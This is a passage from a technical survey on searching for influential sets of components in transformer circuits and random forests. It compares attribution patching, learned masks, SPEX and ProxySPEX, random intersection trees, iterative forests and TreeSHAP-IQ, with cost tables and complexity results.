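The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all the parts, so one run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score every part. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges in the same way.

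The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly to each replacement, which is often a poor assumption. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a test in which EAP's scores accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation in the exact patching effects. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, because choosing the top edges requires only a good ranking.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the true effect into the estimate and two corrections:

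true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, and δᵀHδ measures how much the slope changes from a to a + δ. Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the later layers' response, which contributed 2 to 66 times as much as the patched neuron itself. The two contributions were almost uncorrelated, and a correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates much worse.

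The paper's own method calculates the second term for the whole network, which takes about one more backward pass per part. If the replacement is large, the method divides it into several smaller steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
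|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, where the corrupted prompt contains a random word, even five steps barely help.

Analysts can save work by correcting only the doubtful estimates. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the size of the second term by the size of the estimate, so a value near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate substantially or reverse its sign. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the heads with high scores gave 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation. One of these was head 11 in layer 4, which helps detect repeated names. It ranks 7th by its exact effect but 27th by the gradient estimate,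 and the correction moved it to 12th.

### Why adding up the scores misses redundant parts

Better estimates of single effects don't solve the problem of joint influence. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. We can write AND as the product AB and OR as A + B − AB. Replacing both parts lowers the output from 1 to 0 under every rule in the table, so a method whose scores add up correctly would give A and B scores that total 1 under each rule. The table shows A's scores, and B's are the same.

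| Method | 0.5A + 0.5B | AND: AB | OR: A + B − AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the clean run | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact replacement in the clean run | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient in the corrupted run | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient averaged between the two runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the clean run, the total for OR is 0, so the search would discard both parts even though the output depends entirely on them. For AND, the total is 2, twice the true effect. Exact replacement produces the same errors as the gradient, so the errors come from scoring the parts separately.

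For two parts, the change in the output is approximately

change = (A's own change) + (B's own change) + δ_A H_AB δ_B

where H_AB measures how much A's gradient changes as B moves. Under OR, A and B have no effect of their own in the clean run, H_AB is −1 and both δs are −1. The last term is therefore −1, which is the entire effect. Zhang and Wang leave such cross terms out, because a ranking of single parts doesn't need them, and measuring them for all pairs takes a number of calculations that grows with n².

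The last row of the table describes EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one (*The Tangled Web They Weave*, 2026). All the parts change together along this path. Under OR, A's gradient is 1 at the corrupted end, where B is absent, and falls to 0 at the clean end, so the average is one half. The method can therefore detect redundant parts that a clean gradient misses. But it gives the same scores to AND, OR and the sum of halves, so it doesn't show how the parts combine. It can also miss a backup that is active only for some mixture of values outside the path.

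The method takes a modest amount of compute. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, uses five points on the path, which takes five forward and backward passes regardless of the number of edges. *MIB* also tests a version that moves the activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. A third version, EAP-GP, is meant for cases where the straight path crosses regions where the gradient has flattened out. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library that includes all three approaches, reports that EAP-GP takes about twice as much compute as EAP-IG.

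In trained models too, the effect of removing several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how the small language model Pythia-14M uses context to interpret ambiguous words. At one point in training, removing two attention heads in the same layer did much more damage than removing either alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found the opposite pattern. In each of several models, it removed the five strongest induction heads, a larger group of heads that excluded those five, and both groups together. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the two separate losses summed to well over the joint loss. Removing the five heads alone never eliminated the models' ability to predict repeated text, and in one model it removed only 3.6 percent of the benefit.

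### Learning which edges to keep

A learned mask searches over all the edges together. Each edge has a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its ordinary value, at 0 it carries the corrupted value, and in between it carries a mixture. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers to minimize

KL divergence from the full model + λ × (sum of the mask values)

where λ is the price of keeping an edge. At the end, the analyst rounds the numbers to 0 or 1 and takes the remaining edges as the circuit.

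The number of runs depends on the number of training steps, not on the number of edges. Memory is more of a problem. Mueller and colleagues tested one such method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), and could run it only on the smaller models.

This search assumes that small adjustments lead to a good set. Whether they do can depend on where training begins. Under AND, if both mask values start at 0, raising only one has no effect on the output. The penalty then keeps both at 0, and the search never finds the pair. If both start at 1, training keeps them as long as λ is small.

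Under OR, the penalty works against finding the whole set. Keeping either part reproduces the output with a penalty of λ, while keeping both raises the penalty to 2λ without improving the output. Training therefore drops one, and a tiny difference in the starting values can determine which. This makes a learned mask good for finding a compact circuit but poor for listing backups.

### Refining paths layer by layer

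Another way to narrow the search is to follow information through the network. In 2021 Kaiji Lu, Zifan Wang, Piotr Mardziel and Anupam Datta did this for BERT, an earlier Google language model, in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. Their method repeatedly applies the earlier idea of splitting a network at a layer. A path passes through one node in each layer, and its influence is the product of the derivatives along its steps. By the chain rule, the influences of all the paths add up to the derivative of the output with respect to the input.

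There are too many paths to calculate the influence of each one. With 12 layers and 20 token positions, there are 20¹² possible sequences of positions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. The method starts with all the paths between an input word and the output. Then, layer by layer, it chooses the node that carries the most influence and keeps only the paths through it. With 20 choices in each of 12 layers, that takes 240 comparisons.

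The method works if the best path also looks best at every stage. Suppose one node in the first layer has a total influence of 1.0, spread evenly over ten paths, and another has 0.6, all on one path. The method chooses the first node and finds a path with an influence of 0.1 instead of 0.6. It also returns only one path, so it can miss parts in the same layer that produce the answer together. The paper's main finding was that much of the information in BERT travels through the skip connections, which carry a token's running total past the attention heads.

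### The output as a sum over subsets

The methods so far score parts or edges and then assemble a set. Sparse interaction recovery instead tries to learn how the output depends on every set. Let f(S) be the output after the analyst replaces the parts in S. We can write any such function as a sum with one term for each subset T of the parts:

f(S) = sum over all T of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) × F(T)

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of members of T that the analyst has replaced. We add F(T) if this number is even and subtract it if it is odd. The F(T) are called Fourier coefficients, and each of them is an average:

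F(T) = average over all S of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) × f(S)

For the OR rule with two parts, F(∅) = 0.75, F(A) = F(B) = 0.25 and F(AB) = −0.25. With nothing replaced, the output is 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1. Replacing A changes the sign of every term that contains A, so the output is 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. With both replaced, the output is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

Replacing A in the intact model has no effect, but A's coefficient F(A) is not zero. Twice F(A) is the average drop caused by replacing A when every other part is kept or replaced at random. B is replaced half the time, and replacing A then causes a drop. Random joint replacements can therefore reveal redundancy that one-at-a-time tests miss.

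Each coefficient is an average over subsets, so a random sample of subsets gives an estimate of it, and the same sample can be used for every coefficient. Suppose that f is an accuracy between 0 and 1 and that the analyst has measured it for 5,000 random subsets of 96 heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, the chance that any of the 2⁹⁶ estimated coefficients is wrong by more than 0.17 is less than 1 percent. A few thousand runs therefore contain enough information to identify any very large coefficient, but finding it is difficult because no computer can calculate 2⁹⁶ averages.

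Practical methods assume that only a few coefficients are large (*sparsity*) and that these belong to small sets (*low degree*). *SPEX* (2025) points out that small measurement errors stay small in the Fourier coefficients, whereas the Möbius terms used earlier for interactions can amplify them. In the forest of five trees, the Möbius terms reach +6, but no Fourier coefficient other than the constant is larger than 0.19.

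The assumptions fail for large redundant groups. If the output drops only when all eleven parts of a group are replaced, the coefficients that involve those parts have a size of only 1/2,048. A run that replaces a random half of all the parts will include all eleven about once in 2,048 tries, so only two or three of 5,000 runs would show any effect on average.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX finds the large coefficients by choosing its ablations carefully. As a simple illustration, suppose only one coefficient, F(T), is nonzero. If we measure the output with nothing replaced, and then with each part replaced in turn, the output's sign flips exactly when the replaced part belongs to T. For 96 parts, 97 runs therefore identify T among 7.9 × 10²⁸ possible sets.

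When several coefficients are large, the signs mix. SPEX uses patterns of ablations that combine the coefficients into separate sums, many of which contain only one large coefficient. It can then work out which set each of these coefficients belongs to. Because the sets are assumed to be small, error-correcting codes reduce the number of patterns needed. SPEX's developers modified a 2014 algorithm that, in its original form, failed on every problem the paper considers. They left a theoretical analysis of the modified version for later, so the case for it rests on experiments.

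*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to learn interactions of up to five among 100 factors. That is far fewer than the roughly 79 million such sets, but running a large language model 20,000 times still takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming *hierarchy*, meaning that when a set has a large coefficient, many of its subsets do too.

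To check for hierarchy, they listed the sets with the largest coefficients, dropped one member at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller set was also on the list. On tasks involving film reviews and image captions, it was there more than 80 percent of the time. However, the factors in this test were words and image patches, so hierarchy is more of a guess for attention heads.

ProxySPEX works in four steps:

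1. Replace random subsets of the factors and record the outputs.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from the list of replaced factors. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough on the film reviews and image captions.
4. Use an optimization program to find the set of a given size that the fitted function predicts will have the most effect.

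Step 3 is fast because a tree's coefficients can be computed from those of its branches. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients of the terms without the tested factor, and half the difference gives those of the terms with it.

Boosted trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time, and a useful first split makes the next one easier to find. They have trouble with XOR because, when each part is replaced at random, neither part alone predicts the output, so a first split on either doesn't improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations with ten random sets of five factors, whose smaller subsets had no coefficients of their own.

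### A search over 96 attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. They searched three layers at a time (the first three, layers 14 to 16, and the last three), so each search covered 96 heads. The model answered multiple-choice questions on American history, 120 for the search and the remaining 111 for testing.

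For each group of layers, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads to keep, set the other heads' outputs to zero and measured the accuracy. They scaled up the remaining outputs to compensate, doubling them if half the heads in a layer were zeroed. Each subset took about 1.7 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor, so each group's sample took about two and a half hours.

The goal was to keep 50, 66 or 83 percent of the heads with as little loss of accuracy as possible. There were two baselines:

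- *LASSO* fits a separate effect for each head to the same 5,000 measurements and sets weak effects to zero. It has no interactions.
- *Best of 5,000* draws 5,000 random subsets of the required size and picks the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 search questions.

ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all nine combinations of layers and sizes, by about 1 to 11 percent. The smallest margins amount to roughly one test question, which is worth 0.9 percentage points. The consistent lead is better evidence than any one margin, though all nine comparisons use the same 111 questions.

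It isn't surprising that random choice did worse. There are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to keep 48 heads out of 96, and picking the highest of 5,000 scores on 120 questions also rewards luck. The comparison with LASSO is more informative because both methods learn from the same data. But the margins aren't a direct measure of how much the heads interact. Interactions made up the following shares of the fitted function's variation:

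| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The largest accuracy margin was in the first three layers, where interactions mattered least.

The fitted function also has to predict the effects of sets unlike almost all of those in its data. Random subsets usually keep between 35 and 61 of the 96 heads, but pruning to 83 percent keeps about 80. An analyst who wanted to find a small set to remove from the intact model would face the same problem. The experiment is good evidence that a few thousand runs can guide pruning, but it doesn't show that ProxySPEX would find the smallest set that changes an answer.

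### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues compare circuit searches by corrupting everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. If m is the right answer's lead over the wrong one, a circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(everything corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(everything corrupted))

They measure this for circuits ranging from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. The circuit–model distance, or CMD, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, added new methods in a public competition. Some of the CMD scores are:

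| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Bootstrapping and integer programming | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

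Bootstrapping recalculates the scores on resampled prompts and discards edges whose effect keeps changing sign. Integer programming then chooses the circuit as a whole instead of taking edges greedily. The hybrid ensemble averages three gradient methods and a learned mask.

Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its long running time forced them to use too few examples, and that the effect of one edge may not reliably predict the effect of many. Exact patching also did worse than the gradient methods on a network trained to contain a known circuit. It ranked a real circuit edge above one outside the circuit only 28 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for EAP and 81 percent for the layer-by-layer version of EAP-IG.

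No method is best for every task and model. Bootstrapping with integer programming does well in the table, but it did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. A newer method that scores whole paths got 0.02 on the name task with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen-2.5. Many of the top methods' scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, so their exact order means little.

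The benchmark can also give a circuit a perfect score when the search found only one of two interchangeable heads. Neither set of results includes SPEX or ProxySPEX, so their advantage over LASSO can't be compared with these scores. Pruning results in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggest what such a comparison might find. The paper reports that a model pruned with ProxySPEX can do better on its task than the full model, so the set with the highest accuracy isn't always the one that behaves most like the original.

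### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how many parts there are and how the analyst expects them to combine.

| Situation | Method and approximate cost | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| At most about 20 parts | Test every subset: 2ⁿ runs per prompt | The influential sets differ from prompt to prompt |
| Large model, small budget, mostly separate effects | Attribution patching: two forward runs and a backward pass | Replacing the top parts together has a very different effect from the sum of their scores |
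| Large model, some redundancy likely | EAP-IG: about five forward and backward passes | Using more points on the path changes the ranking |
| Small model, one compact circuit wanted | ACDC: one run per edge per prompt | Visiting the edges in another order gives a different circuit |
| Parts work only together, and there is enough memory | Learned mask: one forward and backward pass per training step | Different starting values give different circuits, or rounding the mask changes the output |
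| One main route through the layers | Path refinement: one comparison per node in each layer | The chosen path carries little of the total influence |
| Up to a few hundred parts in small, hierarchical groups | ProxySPEX: thousands of runs | The fitted function predicts new random ablations poorly |
| Small groups whose members have no effect separately | SPEX: tens of thousands of runs | The same, or more runs keep turning up new large terms |

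The tests of ProxySPEX on words and images used at most 8 × n × log₂ n runs for n factors. That is about 5,000 runs for 96 heads and about 82,000 for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which would take 39 hours at 1.7 seconds each. An analyst with less time can use EAP-IG to select roughly a hundred heads and then apply ProxySPEX to those. The first stage may discard dormant backup heads, but the conditional test that Gong and colleagues used on GPT-2 can catch them. Any discarded head that has a large effect once the found set is replaced belongs in the second search.

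## Searching for influential sets in random forests

The trees in a random forest don't use one another's outputs, so an influential set of trees can be easy to find for a single input, even when there are very many candidate sets. The search is harder when the analyst looks inside the trees or wants one set that works for many inputs.

### Trees, subtrees, splits and paths

An analyst can divide a forest into parts in several ways. The table gives the number of parts of each kind in a forest of 500 full trees of depth 6.

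| Factor | Joint intervention on a set | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | Replace the votes of several trees | 500 |
| Subtree | Replace the results of several subtrees, which matters only for inputs that reach them | 31,500 |
| Split | Replace the yes-or-no results of several tests, which may send the input down other paths | 31,500 |
| Features that share a path | Replace the results of the tests on those features | 32,000 paths |

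Each path amounts to one if-then rule, and *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses the same figure of 32,000 rules to illustrate why tree ensembles are so hard to interpret.

Splits in the same tree can be redundant. Suppose a tree approves anyone with a high income, and approves other applicants only if they own a home. If the income test is reversed for a homeowner with a high income, the applicant goes to the home test and is still approved. Reversing the home test alone changes nothing, because the applicant never reaches it. Reversing both leads to a refusal. The two splits therefore behave like an OR gate, and testing them separately misses the influence of both.

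Changing a feature's value in every test that uses it, across the whole forest, has the same effect as changing the input. An intervention on a feature is therefore internal only if it leaves some of those tests unchanged, for example by changing the feature's value in one tree but not in the others.

### Counting votes instead of searching

Suppose 101 trees all vote "yes" on a loan application. If the analyst reverses 50 votes, "yes" still wins by 51 to 50. Reversing one more gives "no" the majority. Any 51 trees are enough, so there are C(101, 51), or about 2 × 10²⁹, sets that are just sufficient, meaning that reversing every vote in the set changes the answer but reversing only some of them does not.

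There is no point in testing all these sets, because the votes are interchangeable and the analyst only needs to count them, which takes one run of the forest. If *a* trees vote for the winning answer and *b* vote against it, the smallest number of reversals that changes the result is the first whole number above (*a* − *b*)/2. For a vote of 60 to 41, that is 10. Reversing any ten of the 60 winning votes would change the result, so the analyst can choose any of about 75 billion sets.

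The type of intervention still matters. Reversing a tree on the losing side gives the winner another vote, so adding such a tree to a set just large enough to change the outcome undoes the set's effect. The earlier assumption of monotonicity therefore fails for reversals, but it holds if the analyst sets the chosen votes to "no" instead. If the analyst deletes trees, a unanimous forest of 101 trees stays unanimous even after 100 are gone, while with a vote of 60 to 41, the other side wins once 20 trees are deleted from the winning side.

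Many forests average their trees' estimated probabilities instead of counting votes, so the trees are no longer interchangeable. Say a forest approves applicants whose average is above 0.5, and its five trees give one applicant 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, an average of 0.7. They give a second applicant 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Replacing the first tree's output for the first applicant with its output for the second lowers the total by 0.8. Doing the same for the second and third trees lowers it by 0.4 and 0.1. The total must fall by at least 1 to change the decision, so the smallest set consists of the first two trees. Adding trees in order of their effect, largest first, until the decision changes always finds a smallest set, because the effects add up.

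These shortcuts work for one input at a time. Suppose a five-tree forest approves one applicant on the votes of trees 1, 2 and 3, and another on the votes of trees 3, 4 and 5. Setting tree 3 to "no" changes both decisions, while setting any other single tree to "no" changes only one. Both applicants are approved by three votes to two, so the vote counts alone don't reveal which tree can change both decisions.

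With many trees and applicants, finding the smallest set of trees that changes every decision can be as hard as placing cameras in the earlier example of a town. We can represent each of the town's *n* junctions by a tree and each road by an applicant. A junction's tree votes "yes" only for the applicants whose roads end there. We then add *n* − 3 trees that approve everyone and that the analyst may not change, so every applicant wins by one vote. Changing all the decisions therefore requires choosing at least one end of every road, which is the vertex cover problem again.

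### The same expression in three trees

One of the models that Datta and colleagues trained on the US census data in 2017 was a forest of three trees. All three trees contained the same expression, which used the variable for family relationships and was associated with marital status.

They don't compare the influence of one copy with that of all three, but a simplified case shows how the two could differ. Suppose the expression is true for half the population and completely determines each tree's vote. If the analyst replaces one copy with its value for another person, the other two trees outvote that tree, so the copy's influence on the forest is zero. Replacing two or three copies with the same new value gives an influence of 0.5. So someone who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that the forest didn't use marital status.

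Another tree-by-tree approach is to treat each tree as a separate model, but this doesn't measure how much an expression affects the forest. Here the expression has an influence of 0.5 in each of the three trees, which happens to be its influence on the forest too. If those trees belonged to a forest of 101 and the other 98 always outvoted them, it would still have an influence of 0.5 in each of the three, but none on the forest.

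The search by Datta and colleagues avoids both mistakes by testing every subset of the copies. An expression repeated in 100 trees has about 10³⁰ such subsets, but the analyst can start with a single test that replaces all the copies together.

The search can't group expressions that differ, as with the stand-ins for race in the loan example. It can't group a test in one tree for whether age is at most 31 with a test in another for whether age is at most 32, even though the two nearly always give the same result. Such near-copies are probably common, because each tree learns from a different random sample. Exact repetition is more likely for a variable with only a few possible values, such as family relationship.

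### Random intersection trees

Counting votes doesn't show which features the trees use together, and there are usually too many combinations to list. A dataset with 1,000 features has about 166 million triples and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight. Shah and Meinshausen (2013), in *Random Intersection Trees*, avoid the list by starting with large sets and shrinking them. Their method works directly on data in which each feature is either active or inactive, such as words that are present in or absent from a document. It looks for combinations that are common in one class and rare in another:

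1. Draw a random observation from the class of interest and note its active features.
2. Draw another observation from that class and keep only the features active in both.
3. Repeat this several times. The remaining features form a candidate set.
4. Start again many times, and keep the candidates that are rare in the other class.

For example, suppose three of the 1,000 features are active together in half the observations of the class, and each other feature is active in a random 10 percent. All three remain in the candidate set after five draws with probability 0.5⁵, or about 1 in 32. Each other feature remains with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the candidate set rarely contains any of them. After 150 sequences of five draws, the chance of having found the three features together at least once is about 99 percent. A set of eight features that was active equally often would need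 no more draws, because the number needed depends on how common the combination is, not on its size.

The "trees" in the method's name save computation by letting sequences share their first intersections. The method continues each partial result with several different next observations. The first intersections are the slowest because an observation in this example has about 100 active features outside the triple, of which only about ten remain after one intersection and one after two. The method can also abandon a branch once the remaining set is too common in the other class, since any subset of it would be at least as common.

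Shah and Meinshausen prove that the cost grows roughly as p^κ for p features, compared with p^s for checking all combinations of size s. If the other features are independent of the combination, κ only has to be slightly larger than

τ = log(frequency of the combination) / log(frequency of the most common feature)

where both frequencies refer to the class of interest. If the combination is as common as the most common feature, τ is 1 and the cost is nearly proportional to p. If the most common feature is active in half the observations and the combination in a quarter, τ is 2. For 1,000 features, this means a cost on the order of a million (ignoring other factors), against 10¹⁵ for checking all sets of five.

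The method doesn't require the individual features to be informative. Shah and Meinshausen give the example of two features that always agree in one class and are independent in the other. Each feature is equally common in both classes, so a procedure that adds one feature at a time has no basis for picking either. But if each is active half the time, both are active together in 50 percent of the first class and only 25 percent of the second, and intersecting random draws from the first class can reveal the pair. Rare combinations are harder to find. One that appears in 5 percent of the class will be present in all of five draws only about three times in ten million.

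### Iterative random forests

Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, apply the same idea to the paths of a trained forest. The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary random forest and measure each feature's importance by how much its splits help separate the classes.
2. Train a new forest in which important features are more likely to be available at each split. Repeat this a few times.
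3. For every training example and every tree, record the set of features tested on the example's path, along with the leaf's prediction. Run random intersection trees on these sets.
4. Retrain the final weighted forest on 10 to 30 random resamples of the data and repeat the intersections. A combination's stability score is the share of resamples in which it appears.

The weights help because an ordinary forest rarely puts a large combination of features on one path. With 2,500 features, the usual setting limits each split to 50 chosen at random, so any given feature is available at only 2 percent of splits. Reweighting makes the important features available more often, usually near the top of the tree, where splitting on them can expose the importance of other features further down.

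Basu and colleagues say their method takes computation of the same order as a random forest. The computation doesn't grow with the size of the combinations, but the method still trains more than one forest, and five rounds of weighting and 30 resamples would take about 35. In each run, the default settings use 500 intersection trees of depth 5 with two branches at each node, which produce at most 16,000 candidate sets.

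They tested the method on simulated data generated from AND, OR and XOR rules, with 50 to 2,500 features and up to 30 percent of the labels swapped. In many settings, the most stable combination was the complete rule, with as many as eight features. Ordinary forests rarely recovered more than two features.

They also used it to predict which of 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA are active enhancers, which help turn genes on in the early embryo. The features measured which proteins bind to the DNA and how the proteins that package it are modified. The method found 20 pairs of DNA-binding proteins with stability scores above 0.5. Earlier studies had already reported physical interactions for 80 percent of them. This is encouraging, but how strongly it supports the method depends on what share of all possible pairs had reported interactions, and that share may be high for such well-studied proteins.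 One of the larger combinations, with a score of 0.7, contained the proteins Krüppel, Giant and Zelda. When Krüppel binding was low, fewer than 10 percent of the sequences were active, whatever the levels of the other two. When binding was high for all three, 60 percent were active.

A high stability score shows that the forest keeps using the same features together, but not that they interact. If the correct prediction is x₁ + x₂, a tree has to split on both features to approximate it, so the features will often share a path even though their effects add up. Basu and colleagues partly address this by plotting activity against the protein levels, as in the Krüppel example. A more direct check would be to replace the features separately and together in the forest and compute the interaction.

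The iterative method can also miss combinations that random intersection trees would find in the raw data. Shah and Meinshausen warn that any method that starts from the leaves of trained trees will also miss the splits those trees missed. If two features matter only in combination, the first forest may give both a low importance, and reweighting then makes later forests even less likely to use them.

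### Exact interactions from the leaves

When the features of interest are known, an exact calculation can replace the search. The TreeSHAP family of algorithms computes exact Shapley values for the features used by a tree ensemble. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends this to Shapley interaction indices for groups of any size. Its algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, goes through each tree once, passing information about the features from node to node, without evaluating every subset.

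For example, suppose a tree tests two features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Each feature is true for half the population, independently of the other. When a feature is unknown, we follow both branches and weight the results by the share of people who take each one. For someone with both features true, the expected output is 0.25 if we know neither, 0.5 if we know one and 1 if we know both. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25.

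In a larger tree, each leaf contributes to the output only through the features on its own path. A path with six features has 63 non-empty sets of features, so 32,000 such paths can produce interactions in at most about 2 million sets. This is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰ sets that 100 features can form. If two features never share a path, their interaction in an averaging forest is zero. It can also be zero when they do share a path, as the example of x₁ + x₂ showed.

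The calculation is fast for a whole ensemble because the output is an average or weighted sum of the trees' outputs, so a group's interaction in the ensemble is the same average or sum of its interactions in the separate trees. This does not hold for a majority vote. If three trees test x₁, x₂ and x₃ respectively, no two features share a path, and the averaged score contains no interactions. Under a majority vote, however, changing x₁ alters the result only when the other two trees' votes differ, so all three features interact. An analyst who uses interactions computed for the average to explain the vote would miss these interactions.

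### Choosing which trees to keep

Researchers who want a smaller forest also choose sets of trees, though usually to preserve or improve accuracy. *Diversity Conscious Refined Random Forest* (2025) computes the correlation between the predictions of every pair of trees, groups trees whose correlation exceeds a threshold, and keeps the most accurate tree in each group. In a forest trained on breast-cancer data, most pairs were highly correlated before pruning.

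*Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) also divides the trees into groups. From each group it takes either the most representative tree or a new, artificial tree built to represent the group. It argues against picking the individual trees most similar to the rest of the forest, because those trees may also be very similar to each other. Ranking neurons or attention heads by their separate scores has the same weakness.

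Both methods need only each tree's predictions or its similarity to the others, so they avoid searching through all subsets. But a good smaller forest may not show which trees control the original one. Suppose 60 of 101 trees always agree. Together they determine every prediction, so they have as much joint influence as the whole forest. If pruning keeps only one of them and all 41 other trees, that tree has one vote out of 42 and may have very little influence. Giving it 60 votes would preserve the original forest's predictions.

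A stricter kind of pruning requires the smaller ensemble to give the same answers as the original, which is closer to finding a faithful circuit. *PACE* (2026), a paper on pruning and compressing ensembles, cites 2025 work by Emine, Forel, Malek and Vidal on "functionally-identical" pruning of boosted trees.

The methods differ in whether they choose among the forest's internal parts or among its inputs:

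| Method | What it looks for | What it studies |
|---|---|---|
| Program search by Datta and colleagues | An influential expression, several copies of it, or a set of whole trees | Internal parts |
| Random intersection trees | Features that are often active together in one class | Inputs, without a trained forest |
| Iterative random forests | Features that often share a path | Inputs, using the forest's paths as evidence |
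| TreeSHAP-IQ | Interactions between features | Inputs, using the trees to speed up the calculation |
| Tree selection | A smaller forest that predicts well | Internal parts, chosen by similarity or accuracy |

### What makes an ensemble hard to analyse

A forest has many possible simplifications, such as fewer trees or smaller ones, and they don't help equally. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied five questions about a single prediction, for ensembles that take a simple or weighted vote. All five concern input features. The table compares single trees, forests and small ensembles of linear models. (#P is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP, and its hardest members are at least as hard as anything in NP.)

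| Question | One tree | Any number of trees | Fixed number of trees | Linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle the answer? | polynomial time | coNP-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete for two |
| Can changing at most d features reverse the answer? | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time | NP-complete for two |
| Do any d or fewer features settle the answer? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five |
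| How many settings of the other features keep the answer? | polynomial time | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete for one |
| What is a feature's Shapley value? | polynomial time | #P-hard | polynomial time | #P-hard for one |

The hardness result in the last row is consistent with the speed of TreeSHAP because the two concern different outputs. TreeSHAP explains an average or a sum, which can be split up tree by tree, while the hardness result applies to the outcome of the vote.

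A forest with few trees is easier to search because the analyst can list the combinations of leaves. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations, and all inputs that reach the same combination get the same output. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations, which a computer can check easily, but 101 trees with only two leaves each can have up to 2.5 × 10³⁰. Smaller trees therefore don't remove the difficulty if there are still many of them, and Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

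Linear models don't have the same advantage. One linear model can check whether a sum is at least 100, and another whether it is at most 100. If the ensemble accepts an input only when both conditions hold, finding such an input means choosing from a given list of numbers so that the chosen ones add up to exactly 100. This is the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-hard, and Bassan and colleagues use it in their proof for two models. However, the hard cases need weights with many digits, because with small whole numbers a computer can keep track of all the possible totals.

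Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) examine these quantities in combination in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, an extended version of a 2024 conference paper. They consider features that settle an answer and features whose change could reverse it, for single inputs and for whole classes, in forests that take a majority vote. If only the number of trees is small, the running time is polynomial in most cases, but its exponent grows with the number of trees, which is probably unavoidable. If the trees are also small, the problems become fixed-parameter tractable. A tree counts as small if it has few leaves of the rarer kind, so a large fraud-detection tree with only a few "fraud" leaves qualifies.

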